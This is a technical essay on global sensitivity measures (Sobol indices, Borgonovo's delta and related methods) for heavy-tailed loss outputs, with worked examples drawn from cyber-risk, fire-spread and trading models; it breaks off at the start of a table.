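# Moment-independent sensitivity measures for heavy-tailed risk outputs

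## Uncertain inputs, loss distributions and heavy tails

Global sensitivity analysis is the study of how uncertainty in a model's inputs, over their full ranges, leads to uncertainty in its output. Analysts in engineering, finance and climate research use it to find which inputs most need better data. It requires a probability distribution for the inputs, because each possible value of an input is weighted by how likely it is. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, contrast it with local analysis, which examines the model only near one chosen setting of the inputs and needs no such distribution.

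The most familiar measures rank inputs by their share of the output's variance (the average squared distance from its mean). Moment-independent measures compare whole output distributions without relying on any particular moment (the average of some power of the output). Both kinds of measure have problems in risk work, where the output is often a loss and a few rare outcomes may account for most of the expected loss.

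### From uncertain inputs to a distribution of losses

A risk model is a function Y = g(X₁, …, Xₙ) that turns n inputs into an output Y, such as annual damage. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine such models of AI-assisted cyber attacks. Each model has four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. Nobody knows any of the four exactly, so experts supply a best estimate and a range for each.

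Monte Carlo simulation carries those ranges through to the output. The analyst gives every input a probability distribution, then draws one value from each and computes g, many thousands of times. The computed values approximate the unconditional output distribution, which is the distribution of Y with all inputs uncertain. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists this full distribution of outcomes among the method's advantages.

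Suppose the analyst fixes the number of attackers at 50 and lets the other three factors vary as before, which gives a conditional output distribution. The analyst learns something about the damage from knowing that there are 50 attackers if this distribution differs from the unconditional one, for example by being narrower or shifted towards greater damage, and learns nothing if the two are the same.

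In practice, the conditional output distributions can be estimated from a single Monte Carlo sample, without new runs for each fixed value of an input. Borgonovo, Hazen and Plischke, in *A Common Rationale for Global Sensitivity Analysis*, sort the runs by the value of one input and divide them into classes. The outputs within a class approximate the conditional distribution with that input fixed at a point. The same sample can be sorted again for the next input, so the number of model runs does not grow with the number of inputs.

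### The form that sensitivity measures share

The same authors showed that most global measures follow one recipe. Choose a rule ζ that assigns a number to the separation between two distributions. Apply it to the unconditional distribution of Y and the distribution of Y with Xᵢ fixed at some value. Then average over the values of Xᵢ:

ξᵢ = E[ ζ( P(Y), P(Y | Xᵢ) ) ]

Chiani, Borgonovo and colleagues (2025), in *gsaot*, require only that ζ be zero when the two distributions coincide, so an input scores zero if knowing its value tells us nothing about the output. They also recommend plotting the separation against the input's value before averaging, since an input may matter in one part of its range and hardly at all elsewhere. Averaging hides this variation because it weights each value by its probability, so a value that occurs once in a thousand draws gets a weight of one in a thousand.

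Everything else depends on the choice of ζ. The crudest choice compares only the means. Da Veiga (2013) pointed out in *Global Sensitivity Analysis with Dependence Measures* that the squared difference between the unconditional and conditional means averages to Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]), which the best-known variance-based index uses. The drop in variance, Var(Y) − Var(Y | Xᵢ = x), has the same average. It can be negative at a particular x, because learning an input sometimes leaves the analyst less sure of the output, so Borgonovo and colleagues do not count it as a distance between distributions. Borgonovo's delta uses the area between the unconditional and conditional densities, and PAWN uses the largest vertical gap between the corresponding cumulative distributions.

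### First-order and total-order indices

The variance-based measures carry the name of the mathematician Ilya Sobol'. The first-order index of an input is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

Imagine that the analyst could learn the true value of Xᵢ and nothing else. Sᵢ is the share of the output variance that this knowledge would remove on average. The total-order index reverses the thought experiment. The analyst learns every input except Xᵢ, a collection written X₋ᵢ, and STᵢ is the share of variance that would remain on average:

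STᵢ = E[Var(Y | X₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y) = 1 − Var(E[Y | X₋ᵢ]) / Var(Y)

First-order and total-order indices differ when inputs interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another. Suppose a loss is Y = A × B, where A is the number of successful attacks and B is the damage per attack. A and B are independent, each with mean 1 in suitable units, and their standard deviations are 1 and 2. The variance of Y is then 9. Learning A alone removes 1 of the 9 units, and learning B alone removes 4. The remaining 4 come from the interaction and disappear only when the analyst knows both inputs. A therefore has a first-order index of 0.11 and a total-order index of 0.56, while B has 0.44 and 0.89. An analyst who saw only the first-order index for A might well decide not to fund research on it.

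*Sensitivity analysis using Sobol' indices*, a page in the OpenTURNS software documentation, gives the general decomposition of variance. When the inputs are independent, the variance of Y splits exactly into a part for each input, a part for each pair, and so on up to all inputs together. Sobol indices still exist for dependent inputs, but some of these properties fail. In a model of how metals deform under load, with ten uncertain parameters, Francom and Nachtsheim found that one parameter by itself accounted for about 70% of the variance and two others for about 10% and 5%. Interactions were small, with the largest accounting for 6%.

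Both indices have Var(Y) in the denominator, and for some losses Var(Y) is infinite.

### Heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail when the probability of exceeding a large loss falls more slowly than exponentially. The standard example is the Pareto distribution. Its survival function, the probability that the loss exceeds y, is

P(Y > y) = (m / y)^α for y ≥ m

where m is the smallest possible loss and α is the tail index. With α = 1.1, doubling the loss cuts the probability of exceeding it by a factor of about 2.1, and it does so at every scale, from one million to two million or from one trillion to two. Under an exponential distribution each doubling squares the probability instead: a loss with a 1% chance of being exceeded has a double with a chance of 0.01%, and the next doubling takes that to one in a hundred million.

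Real losses need not follow the Pareto formula at every value. *Economic Networks* (2022) defines a Pareto tail by its behaviour at large values, where y^α × P(Y > y) approaches a positive constant as y grows. It also notes that every moment of order α or higher is then infinite. The expected loss is therefore infinite when α ≤ 1. When 1 < α ≤ 2, the expected loss is finite but the variance is infinite. The lognormal distribution, which describes a quantity whose logarithm follows a bell curve, also meets the earlier definition of a heavy tail, but all its moments are finite.

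*A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (2023) cites analyses of several datasets that call for models without a finite variance or even a finite mean. It also describes fundamental difficulties in testing whether a mean is finite. Every sample has a finite average, and settling the question would require observing losses larger than any yet seen. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) reserves the term "extremely heavy-tailed" for power laws with α at most 1. Expected loss cannot rank options exposed to such losses, because it is infinite for all of them.

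### How much of the expected loss lies in the tail

Two further definitions make it possible to say how much the rare outcomes contribute. The quantile at level q is the loss that Y stays at or below with probability q. For a continuous distribution it is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function F, and finance calls it value-at-risk. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst given fraction of cases, and Leeuwenkamp (2023), in *Making heads or tails of systemic risk measures*, writes it as an average of quantiles:

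VaR_q = F⁻¹(q)

ES_q = (1 / (1 − q)) × ∫ VaR_u du, with u running from q to 1

The quantile marks where the tail begins but does not measure how large the losses beyond it are. If every loss above the 99% quantile became ten times larger, that quantile would not change, but the expected shortfall at 99% would rise tenfold.

For a Pareto loss, the quantile is m × (1 − q)^(−1/α), and for α above 1 the expected shortfall is α / (α − 1) times the quantile. The worst fraction p of outcomes accounts for a share p^(1 − 1/α) of the expected loss, found by multiplying the expected shortfall by p and dividing by the mean.

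| Tail index α | Mean (m = 1) | Variance | Share from worst 1% | Share from worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | finite | 4.6% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 2 | infinite | 10% | 3.2% |
| 1.5 | 3 | infinite | 22% | 10% |
| 1.25 | 5 | infinite | 40% | 25% |
| 1.1 | 11 | infinite | 66% | 53% |

If the minimum loss in the last row is 1 million dollars, the median loss is 1.9 million and the mean is 11 million, so about 93% of outcomes fall below the mean. The 99% quantile is 66 million, and losses above it average 724 million. The worst 0.1% of outcomes account for more than half of the expected loss. For an exponentially distributed loss, even the worst 1% would account for under 6%.

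*Beware the Gini Index! A New Inequality Measure* (2021) describes the "one-big jump" phenomenon, in which the largest observation in a big sample is on average of the same order as the sum of all observations when the tail index is below 1. According to the paper, a summary that is robust against extremes describes a heavy-tailed distribution poorly, because the extremes are a genuine and sizeable part of the distribution. Statisticians usually prefer robust summaries on the assumption that extreme data points are probably errors. The paper's objection to robust summaries also bears on sensitivity measures, which are themselves summaries.

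### The loss and the probability of catastrophe

So far Y has been a loss. Many risk models instead output the probability of a catastrophe, which behaves so differently from a loss that a result about one may be false for the other.

Let θ be the parameters that are fixed but unknown to the analyst, namely the rate of attacks, the probability that each step of an attack works, and the tail index of the damage. Uncertainty about θ is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge and more research could reduce it. Even an analyst who knew θ perfectly could not predict next year's loss L exactly, because chance variation (aleatory uncertainty) would remain. If a catastrophe is a loss above some level c, its probability is a function of θ, p(θ) = P(L > c | θ).

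Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, compute a probability of this general kind by multiplying the success probabilities of the steps along a single attack path, each conditional on the steps before it. The product lies between 0 and 1 whatever values the experts supply, so its variance cannot exceed one quarter, all its moments exist, and it cannot have a power-law tail.

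Rare cases can dominate the average of an uncertain probability. Suppose an analyst gives a 5% chance to a pessimistic set of parameters under which catastrophe has probability 0.5, and a 95% chance to an optimistic set under which it has probability 0.001. The overall probability is 2.6%, and the pessimistic set contributes 96% of it. This resembles the concentration in a heavy-tailed loss, but all moments of the probability are finite.

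The choice of output also changes which inputs can matter. An input that affects only how bad a catastrophe becomes after it passes the level c has no influence on p(θ), but it may determine most of the expected loss.

A simulation can separate the two kinds of uncertainty with two loops. The outer loop draws parameters, and the inner loop draws chance outcomes given those parameters. The methodology paper mentions this design as a possible extension but uses a single loop over the parameters for simplicity, so all the spread in its results reflects lack of knowledge. In the cyber-attack models, the output is therefore the experts' uncertainty about the *expected* annual harm, E[L | θ]. This is a third quantity, which can exceed 1 and lacks the year-to-year swings of the loss itself. An analyst certain that losses follow the Pareto distribution in the last row of the table would report an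 expected loss of 11 million dollars with no spread, although actual losses would range from 1 million into the billions. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They think damage per attack is likely to have a fat tail, in which rare catastrophic outcomes contribute much of the expected harm, and suggest modelling such tails separately.

Uncertainty about a parameter can also create a heavy tail. Suppose the analyst knows only that α lies between 1 and 2, and treats all values in that range as equally likely. Each α gives a finite mean, α / (α − 1) times the minimum loss, but this mean grows so fast as α approaches 1 that its average over the range is infinite. The expected loss therefore depends mostly on how much probability the analyst assigns to values of α near 1, which ordinary losses do little to rule out.

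People usually rank inputs for a practical purpose, such as deciding where to spend a research budget. In the case with tail index 1.1, one outcome in every thousand supplies more than half of the expected loss. One input might determine the size of that rare loss while another shifts the 999 ordinary outcomes. Which inputs should rank first when rare losses make up most of the expected loss?

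## What variance-based rankings show when losses are heavy-tailed

A tail driver is an input whose uncertainty governs the probability or size of the largest losses. When rare losses supply most of the expected loss, a useful ranking should place tail drivers near the top. Lagnoux (2015), in *A survey on sensitivity analysis*, observed that Sobol indices are suited to studying how inputs move the output around its mean, and that an extreme quantile could well depend on different inputs. That observation is weaker than the claim that tail drivers rank low in variance-based rankings.

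That claim is too broad, because its truth depends on which index the analyst computes, whether the output is the loss or its logarithm, and whether the variance is finite. Where it is true, the defect would be serious, because some analysts have no other ranking to consult. According to *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026), Sobol indices are the only global method used in the literature on real options, which values investments that a firm can postpone or abandon.

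### Inputs that change only the spread

Suppose Y is a trading firm's net loss in a year, with profits counted as negative losses:

Y = X₁ + exp(X₂) × Z

X₁ is the amount by which running costs exceed the budget, Z is the random market movement, and exp(X₂) is the size of the firm's positions. X₁, X₂ and Z are independent standard normal variables.

X₂ drives the tail of the loss distribution. When X₂ is 0, the probability of a loss above 10 is less than one in a trillion. When X₂ is 2, a value it exceeds about once in 44 draws, that probability is 9%. The expected loss is the same in both cases because Z has mean zero, and scaling it does not change that. The first-order index of X₂ depends only on how the conditional mean E[Y | X₂] varies. That mean is constant here, so the index is exactly zero.

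| Input | First-order index | Total-order index |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ (running costs) | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| X₂ (size of positions) | 0 | 0.56 |
| Z (luck) | 0.32 | 0.88 |

The variance of Y is 1 + e², or about 8.4. X₁ contributes 1 of this and Z alone contributes e. The remaining e² − e comes from the interaction between X₂ and Z, which only the total-order index counts. An analyst who saw only the first-order indices would stop studying position sizes and keep studying running costs.

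The Ishigami function, a standard test case for sensitivity methods, is sin X₁ + 7 sin² X₂ + 0.1 X₃⁴ sin X₁, with each input uniformly distributed between −π and π. Borgonovo, Castaings and Tarantola pointed out in *Moment Independent Importance Measures* that X₃ has a first-order index of zero although fixing it changes the output distribution. Its total-order index is 0.24. The output always lies between −10.7 and 17.7, so a first-order index can miss an input's influence even when the output has no heavy tail.

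Total-order indices solve that problem, but they still treat unusually good and unusually bad outcomes alike. Lagnoux gave the example Y = X₁ + X₂, where X₁ is exponentially distributed with mean 1 and X₂ is the negative of an independent input with the same distribution. Each has a Sobol index of one half, so a variance-based ranking places them equal. If Y is a loss, however, X₁ produces the large losses and X₂ the large gains. Lagnoux also computed an index designed for a chosen quantile of Y. As that quantile moved towards the top of the distribution, the index of X₁ approached 1 and that of X₂ approached 0.

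### Rankings computed on logarithms

Analysts often take the logarithm of an output that ranges over several orders of magnitude. Iman and Hora (1990), in *A Robust Measure of Uncertainty Importance*, did so for fault trees, which are diagrams of how smaller failures combine to make a whole system fail. They wanted to know which events contributed most to uncertainty about how often the system fails. They discussed three measures: the expected reduction in the variance of the failure frequency, the expected reduction in the variance of its logarithm, and shifts in the quantiles of the frequency.

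Castaings, Borgonovo and colleagues (2012) report in *Sampling Strategies in Density-Based Sensitivity Analysis* that other analysts used logarithms because variance-based estimates lacked robustness, with outliers strongly influencing the results when inputs or outputs had fat tails. The problem is common. Castaings and colleagues' own test model computes the highest radiation dose that people would receive from a nuclear waste site, and its output was so skewed that they plotted its fourth root.

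In a risk model, though, the outliers are the large losses. On a logarithmic scale, the step from $1 million to $1 billion counts the same as the step from $1 to $1,000, so taking logarithms can reverse a ranking. Suppose a loss is Y = A × B, where log A is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and B is 100 with probability 1% and 1 otherwise. The 1% of cases where B is 100 supply about half of the expected loss, so B drives the tail.

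| Input | First-order index, raw loss | Total-order index, raw loss | Either index, logarithm of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (ordinary variation) | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| B (rare multiplication by 100) | 0.36 | 0.97 | 0.17 |

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, log A + log B. This removes the interaction, so the first-order and total-order indices become equal. B ranks first on the raw scale by either index but a distant second on the logarithmic scale.

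The logarithmic ranking shows which input best predicts the order of magnitude of the loss, but it can mislead someone who uses it to decide what drives the loss in dollars. Castaings and colleagues cite Saltelli and Sobol', who objected in 1995 that the results of a variance-based analysis on rescaled data do not carry back easily to the original model. The mathematical reason, which Lagnoux gives, is that Sobol indices keep their values only under linear transformations. In the example, converting the average of log Y back into a loss gives 1.05, while the expected loss is 3.28. Most of that gap comes from the rare case in which B equals 100.

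### When the variance is infinite

One advantage of taking logarithms is that the logarithm of a Pareto-distributed loss has finite variance, 1/α², for every tail index α. The variance of the loss itself is infinite when α is 2 or less, and so is the denominator of both Sobol indices. For the input that drives the tail, the numerator is usually infinite as well, so the ratio is undefined.

Castaings and colleagues report that Soofi (1994), in *Capturing the Intangible Concept of Information*, argued that variance cannot compare the uncertainty of two Pareto distributions if either has a tail index below 2, whereas their densities can always be compared. Entropy, which measures how thinly a distribution spreads its probability, remains finite in such cases. For a Pareto distribution with minimum m and tail index α, it equals ln(m/α) + 1/α + 1. With m = 1, entropy is 1.81 for a tail index of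 1.1 and 1.26 for a tail index of 1.5, so the distribution with the heavier tail is more uncertain by this measure.

A sensitivity measure may be finite and still give a low rank to the input that drives the tail. For example, suppose the output is the product of a Pareto input with tail index 1.5 and an independent lognormal input whose logarithm has standard deviation 1. Only the Pareto input gives the output its power-law tail, but the Sobol indices for the logarithm of the output are 0.31 for the Pareto input and 0.69 for the lognormal input.

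An analyst may not notice that the raw variance is infinite, because every sample has a finite variance and the software still returns an index. When a loss has a tail index below 2, its square has a tail index below 1, so the one-big-jump principle applies to the squares. A single run may account for much of the estimated variance, and the estimate keeps growing as the analyst adds runs. Ten times as many runs typically double the estimate when the tail index is 1.5 and multiply it by between six and seven when the index is 1.1.

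When losses are heavy-tailed, estimated first-order indices can fall close to zero. Suppose an analyst sorts N runs by the value of one input and divides them into K equal classes, and one run is so large that it makes up nearly all of the sample variance. Averaging within a class dilutes that run, and the estimated index is about K/N. With 10,000 runs and 50 classes, this is 0.005 whether the input drives the tail or is irrelevant, so any ranking of the inputs is mostly due to chance.

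Capping losses, on the grounds that nobody can lose more than everything, makes the variance-based indices defined, but their values then depend on where the analyst sets the cap. For example, let Y = X₁ + X₂, where X₁ is a Pareto loss with minimum 1 and tail index 1.5, and X₂ is an ordinary loss with standard deviation 10. The analyst replaces any value of X₁ above the cap with the cap.

| Cap on X₁ | Probability of reaching the cap | Mean of X₁ | Sobol index of X₁ |
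|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.80 | 0.23 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a million | 2.98 | 0.80 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion | 3.00 | 0.98 |

X₁ ranks second with the lowest cap and first with the other two. An analyst could rarely tell from data which cap is right, because only about one in a hundred samples of 10,000 runs would contain a value that distinguishes the last two rows.

### When the tail dominates the variance

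Raising the cap from 10,000 to 1,000,000 adds less than 1% to the mean of X₁ but makes its variance ten times larger. Variance is based on squared deviations, so extreme losses affect it more than they affect the expected loss. If the worst fraction p of outcomes contributes a share s of the expected loss μ, the average squared loss is at least s²μ²/p. This lower bound is 25μ² when the worst 1% of outcomes contribute half of the expected loss. An input that determines whether those outcomes occur will usually account for a large part of the variance, contrary to the claim about tail drivers.

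Chen and Li (2024), in *Comparison of global sensitivity analysis methods for a fire spread model*, found a case of this kind and regarded it as a fault in the Sobol index. They used the Dry Eucalypt model, which predicts how fast a fire advances through Australian eucalypt forest from air temperature, relative humidity, wind speed and fuel age. At wind speeds up to 5 km/h, neither wind speed nor fuel age affects the result. Above 5 km/h, the model adds a term that grows with both. Temperature and humidity set a moisture factor that multiplies the whole expression. With the other inputs at their means, the predicted spread is about 53 metres per hour at any wind speed up to 5 km/h and about 106 at 5.7 km/h.

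Chen and Li gave each input an independent normal distribution and redrew any value that fell outside a set range. Humidity had a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Wind speed had a standard deviation of 0.5 km/h, and they moved its mean from 2 to 8 km/h in steps of 0.1. All the measures they compared gave the same ranking while the wind speed stayed almost entirely on one side of the threshold, but they disagreed when it could fall on either side. The table gives their results for a mean wind speed of 4.7 km/h, with ranks in brackets. Mutual information is the average drop in the output's entropy when an input becomes known.

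| Input | Total-order Sobol index | Delta | Mutual information | PAWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | 0.92 (1) | 0.35 (1) | 0.61 (2) | 0.50 (2) |
| Humidity | 0.10 (2) | 0.19 (2) | 0.80 (1) | 0.61 (1) |
| Temperature | 0.01 (4) | 0.11 (3) | 0.03 (3) | 0.21 (3) |
| Fuel age | 0.02 (3) | 0.10 (4) | 0.01 (4) | 0.08 (4) |

The disagreement about wind and humidity is much larger than the estimation error. The order of temperature and fuel age under delta could be due to estimation error, because their confidence intervals overlap.

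Chen and Li attribute the rankings to the output's long upper tail, which is caused by the wind sometimes crossing the threshold. The output variance was 246. Fixing the wind speed at 4.7 km/h removed the tail and cut the variance to 20. Fixing the humidity drew the outputs closer together but left the tail in place, and at a humidity of 16% the variance rose to 306. Entropy depends on how concentrated the whole output is, so mutual information ranked humidity first. PAWN also ranked humidity first because fixing the humidity shifted the cumulative distribution noticeably at every value, while fixing the wind at a speed below the threshold had only a limited effect on it. Delta ranked wind first because a high fixed wind speed moved the output into a very different range.

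They call the Sobol ranking "radical" and warn that it could mislead, because it implies that fixing the wind speed controls nearly all of the output uncertainty. This is accurate for variance, since the total-order indices of the other three inputs add up to 0.13, so learning the wind speed alone would remove at least 87% of the variance. Whether 0.92 overstates the importance of wind depends on the purpose. Humidity is well worth measuring to predict the usual rate of spread, and an index of 0.10 understates its importance for that. Evacuation planners, however, worry about the fast fires, which occur when the wind passes 5 km/h.

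The results for other wind speeds favour the Sobol index for that second purpose. As the mean wind speed rose, wind overtook humidity in the Sobol ranking at 4.2 km/h, when it crossed the threshold in only about 5% of cases. Wind overtook humidity at 4.6 km/h for delta, 4.8 for mutual information and 4.9 for PAWN, and at 4.9 it crossed the threshold in about 42% of cases. So when fast fires were uncommon, only the Sobol index ranked their cause, wind, first. The evidence is limited because all the inputs are bounded and the output has nothing like a power-law tail. Also, at the mean of 4.7 km/h used in the table, the wind crosses the threshold in 27% of cases, which is too often to represent a rare catastrophe.

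### When variance is an adequate summary

According to Castaings and colleagues, variance is sufficient to describe uncertainty if either the decision-maker has a quadratic utility function or the output is normally distributed. With quadratic utility, the harm from a loss y can be written as y + by² for some constant b, so the expected harm depends only on the mean and variance of the loss. The mean and variance also describe a normal distribution completely.

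Heavy-tailed losses violate the normality condition by definition. Quadratic utility is possible in principle, but it makes expected harm infinite when the tail index is 2 or less, so it cannot rank options in the cases where a ranking is most needed. With a lighter tail, a decision-maker who thinks harm grows with the square of the loss could rely on variance, but for one who cares about expected loss, variance gives too much weight to the extremes.

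In 2006 Borgonovo constructed a case in which learning an input raises the variance. Borgonovo and colleagues later returned to the same model:

Y = exp(X₁) × |sin X₂|

In the original version, X₁ and X₂ are normal with means 0 and 1, both with standard deviation 1, and the variance of Y is 2.72. A decision-maker can learn X₂ for a very small fee and finds that it equals 1, which raises the variance of Y to 3.31. Anyone who equates uncertainty with variance would conclude that perfect information about X₂ had made them less certain, and would refuse to pay for it. Refusing would break a basic rule of decision analysis, because the fee is far below the expected value of the information.

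This is strong evidence against using variance to measure what someone knows, but weaker evidence against the rankings, because the first-order index averages over all values of X₂, and on average learning X₂ still reduces the variance by about a tenth. The result also depends on the scale. The logarithm of Y is X₁ + log |sin X₂|, so learning any value of X₂ reduces the variance of log Y to 1. On the raw scale, learning that X₂ equals 1 raises the expected output from 1.09 to 1.39, and the spread grows with it. The fire model behaved similarly when Chen and Li fixed the humidity at a low value. Learning that large losses are more likely is valuable to a risk analyst even though it increases the variance.

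Cousin, Janon and colleagues (2019), in *On the consistency of Sobol indices with respect to stochastic ordering*, give a reason to keep Sobol indices as one measure among others. When the output is a product of functions of one input each, an input's total-order index cannot fall if its distribution becomes more dispersed and shifts towards higher values, provided that the logarithm of its function is increasing and convex. In one of their examples, the output is the 90% value-at-risk of a portfolio, and the inputs are the portfolio's average growth rate and its volatility. Widening the range of the volatility from 0–1 to 0–2 raised its total-order index from 0.64 to 0.87 and lowered that of the growth rate from 0.41 to 0.20.

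The theorem's conditions are necessary. For the output exp(exp(X₁)) × exp(X₂) × exp(X₃), Cousin and colleagues found that X₁ had an index of 0.65 when it ranged from 0 to 1, and 0.90 when it ranged from 1 to 1.9. The index was higher over the second, narrower range because the function is much steeper there. Their theorem compares one input under two distributions, so it does not guarantee that the riskiest of several inputs will rank first.

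### Which index fails on which scale

For a raw-scale loss with finite variance, the first-order index ranks a tail driver as unimportant when the driver changes only the spread of the loss. The total-order index was high for the tail drivers in the examples above: 0.56 for the size of the trading positions, 0.97 for the rare multiplication by 100 and 0.92 for the wind speed. But it is also high for inputs that only multiply a rare loss, such as the ordinary factor A, which scored 0.64 although it does not affect whether the rare event happens.

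On the logarithmic scale, both indices can rank a tail driver last if it acts rarely. When the tail index is 2 or less, neither index exists on the raw scale, and any estimate reflects the particular sample or the analyst's chosen cap. An analyst using variance for a heavy-tailed loss should therefore compute total-order indices on the raw loss and check whether the estimated variance settles as the number of runs grows. If the variance keeps rising, the indices are unreliable. A variance that settles is weaker evidence that they are reliable, because the sample may not yet contain the largest losses.

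## Borgonovo's delta

Borgonovo's delta compares the density of the output before and after the analyst learns the value of an input. It exists even for a loss whose mean is infinite.

### From fault trees to whole distributions

The measure grew out of probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers estimate how often a complex system will fail. In *A matrix-based approach to uncertainty and sensitivity analysis for fault trees*, Iman (1987) ranked the events in a fault tree by the expected drop in the variance of the failure frequency, Var(Y) − E[Var(Y | Xᵢ)]. Dividing this by Var(Y) gives the first-order index, which ranks the inputs in the same order.

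Borgonovo (2007), in *A new uncertainty importance measure*, objected that the variance only summarises the full distribution that represents a decision-maker's knowledge of an output. Andrea Saltelli had asked that a sensitivity method cover the full ranges of the inputs, give numerical results and work for any model. Borgonovo added a fourth requirement, moment independence.

Two earlier measures were intended to meet it. In 1994 Park and Ahn compared output densities using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two densities. Borgonovo and colleagues later pointed out that the divergence fails when fixing an input makes some outputs impossible. For example, if X₁ in the Ishigami function is fixed between 0 and π, the output cannot be negative. The conditional density of negative outputs is then zero, so the ratio has a zero in its denominator.

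In 2000 Chun, Han and Tak compared quantiles instead:

CHTᵢ = √( ∫ (y¹_u − y⁰_u)² du ) / E[Y⁰], with u running from 0 to 1

Here y⁰_u is the output's quantile at level u in the base case, and y¹_u is the same quantile after some change to input i. The analyst has to choose the change, such as removing the input's uncertainty, altering its range or giving it another type of distribution. Borgonovo wanted a measure that needed no such choice and reflected only what the analyst currently believes. Heavy tails also cause problems for the formula, because it divides by the mean and its numerator is infinite if the change turns a loss with infinite variance into one with finite variance.

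### The area between two densities

Let f_Y be the unconditional density of the output and f_{Y|Xᵢ=x} its density when input i equals x. Borgonovo defined the shift as the area between the two curves, and delta as half the average shift over the values of the input:

s(x) = ∫ | f_Y(y) − f_{Y|Xᵢ=x}(y) | dy

δᵢ = ½ E[ s(Xᵢ) ]

Half the area between two densities is known as the total variation distance, so delta is the average total variation distance between the unconditional and conditional distributions. This distance is also a difference between two probabilities. Let A be the set of outputs where f_Y is the higher curve. Both curves enclose an area of 1, so the amount by which f_Y exceeds the other curve on A equals the amount by which it falls short elsewhere. Each amount is therefore half of s(x), which gives

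½ s(x) = P(Y ∈ A) − P(Y ∈ A | Xᵢ = x)

Removing points from A, or adding points where f_Y is lower, cannot increase the difference, so no other set of outputs gives a larger one. The total variation distance is therefore the largest change in the probability of any event.

For example, let Y be the sum of three independent standard normal inputs, and suppose one of them is known to be zero, its mean. The mean of Y stays at zero, but its variance falls from 3 to 2. The two densities cross at about −1.56 and 1.56. The probability that Y lies between these points rises from 63% to 73%, so the total variation distance is 0.10. Borgonovo and colleagues found that this is the smallest shift any value of the input can cause, and that s(x) approaches its maximum of 2 as the input moves towards either extreme. Delta, the average total variation distance over all values of the input, is 0.224.

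Densities are convenient for defining delta but not required. *Simultaneous estimation of complementary moment independent sensitivity measures for reliability analysis* (2019) defines delta through the total variation distance, which also covers discrete outputs such as whether a system fails. It treats delta as a measure of dependence. For a continuous input, delta equals the total variation distance between the actual joint distribution of Xᵢ and Y and the joint distribution they would have if they were independent.

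### Properties

**Range.** Half the area between two densities equals 1 minus the area they share. It is 0 if the curves coincide and 1 if they do not overlap, so its average also lies between 0 and 1.

Delta is zero if and only if Y is independent of Xᵢ. Under independence, every conditional density equals the unconditional one, so delta is zero. Conversely, shifts are never negative, so they can average zero only if they are zero for almost every value of Xᵢ, which means Y is independent of Xᵢ. The first-order index can be zero even when Y depends on the input, as it is for X₃ in the Ishigami function.

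An input with a delta of zero may still matter in combination with another. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and Y is the fractional part of their sum. Learning either input alone leaves Y uniform between 0 and 1, so both deltas are zero, but learning both inputs determines Y. Each input has a total-order index of 1. Like the first-order index, delta measures the effect of learning one input while the others remain unknown.

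**All inputs together.** Delta extends to a group of inputs by fixing all of them at once. Fixing every input reduces the output to a single number. A continuous distribution gives any single number a probability of zero, so the total variation distance is 1 and the joint delta is 1. For discrete outputs, the joint delta is less than 1. If the output only records whether a catastrophe occurs, with probability p, the joint delta is 2p(1 − p). When p is 1%, this is about 0.02, even though the inputs fully determine the output.

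**Bounds for pairs.** Write δ_{j|i} for the average further shift from learning Xⱼ when Xᵢ is already known. Then

δᵢ ≤ δᵢⱼ ≤ δᵢ + δ_{j|i}

The upper bound follows from the triangle inequality, because the distance from the unconditional density to the density given both inputs is at most the distance to the density given Xᵢ plus the distance from that density to the one given both. Borgonovo inferred the lower bound from δ_{j|i} never being negative, which does not prove it. The bound is still correct, because the density given Xᵢ is an average of the densities given both inputs, and the distance to an average is never more than the average distance.

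None of these arguments requires independent inputs, so delta keeps its definition and bounds when the inputs are correlated. But an input can then have a positive delta even if changing it would not change the output. Suppose the model is Y = X₁, where X₁ and X₂ are normal variables with a correlation of 0.71. The delta of X₂ is 0.31, although the model never uses X₂, because knowing X₂ gives the analyst some information about X₁ and therefore about Y.

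Delta is **monotone invariant**, meaning that it keeps its value when Y is replaced by z(Y) for any strictly increasing function z, such as the logarithm. Borgonovo and colleagues proved this by changing variables. If z has derivative z′, the density of z(Y) is f_Y(y) / z′(y), and a small interval dy becomes z′(y) dy. The derivative cancels for both the unconditional and conditional densities, so the area between them is unchanged. A shorter proof uses events. "The loss exceeds $1 million" and "the base-10 logarithm of the loss exceeds 6" are the same event, so they have the same probability. Every event about Y corresponds to one about z(Y) in this way, so the largest change in probability is the same. A cap on losses is not strictly increasing, because it gives all losses above the cap the same value.

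Borgonovo and colleagues illustrated delta's invariance to monotonic transformations with five independent standard normal inputs. For the sum of the inputs, each has a delta of 0.160 and a first-order index of 0.20. If the output is instead the product of the inputs' exponentials, each delta is still 0.160, because the logarithm of the product is the same sum, but each first-order index falls to 0.012. Ranking inputs by delta therefore avoids the reversals that taking logarithms can cause in variance-based rankings.

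### Checking the Beta example

Borgonovo (2007) illustrates the calculation with an output between 0 and 1 whose unconditional distribution is Beta(1, 3), where Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to y^(a−1) (1 − y)^(b−1). One input has four equally likely values, which give the conditional distributions Beta(2, 3), Beta(5, 3), Beta(7, 3) and Beta(9, 3).

Each conditional density crosses the unconditional density once inside the range. The unconditional density is higher below that point, so half the area between the two curves equals the unconditional probability of falling below the point minus the conditional probability. For a conditional distribution of Beta(2, 3), the unconditional density is 3(1 − y)² and the conditional density is 12y(1 − y)², and they cross at y = 0.25.

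| Conditional distribution | Crossing point | Unconditional probability below it | Conditional probability below it | Half-area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
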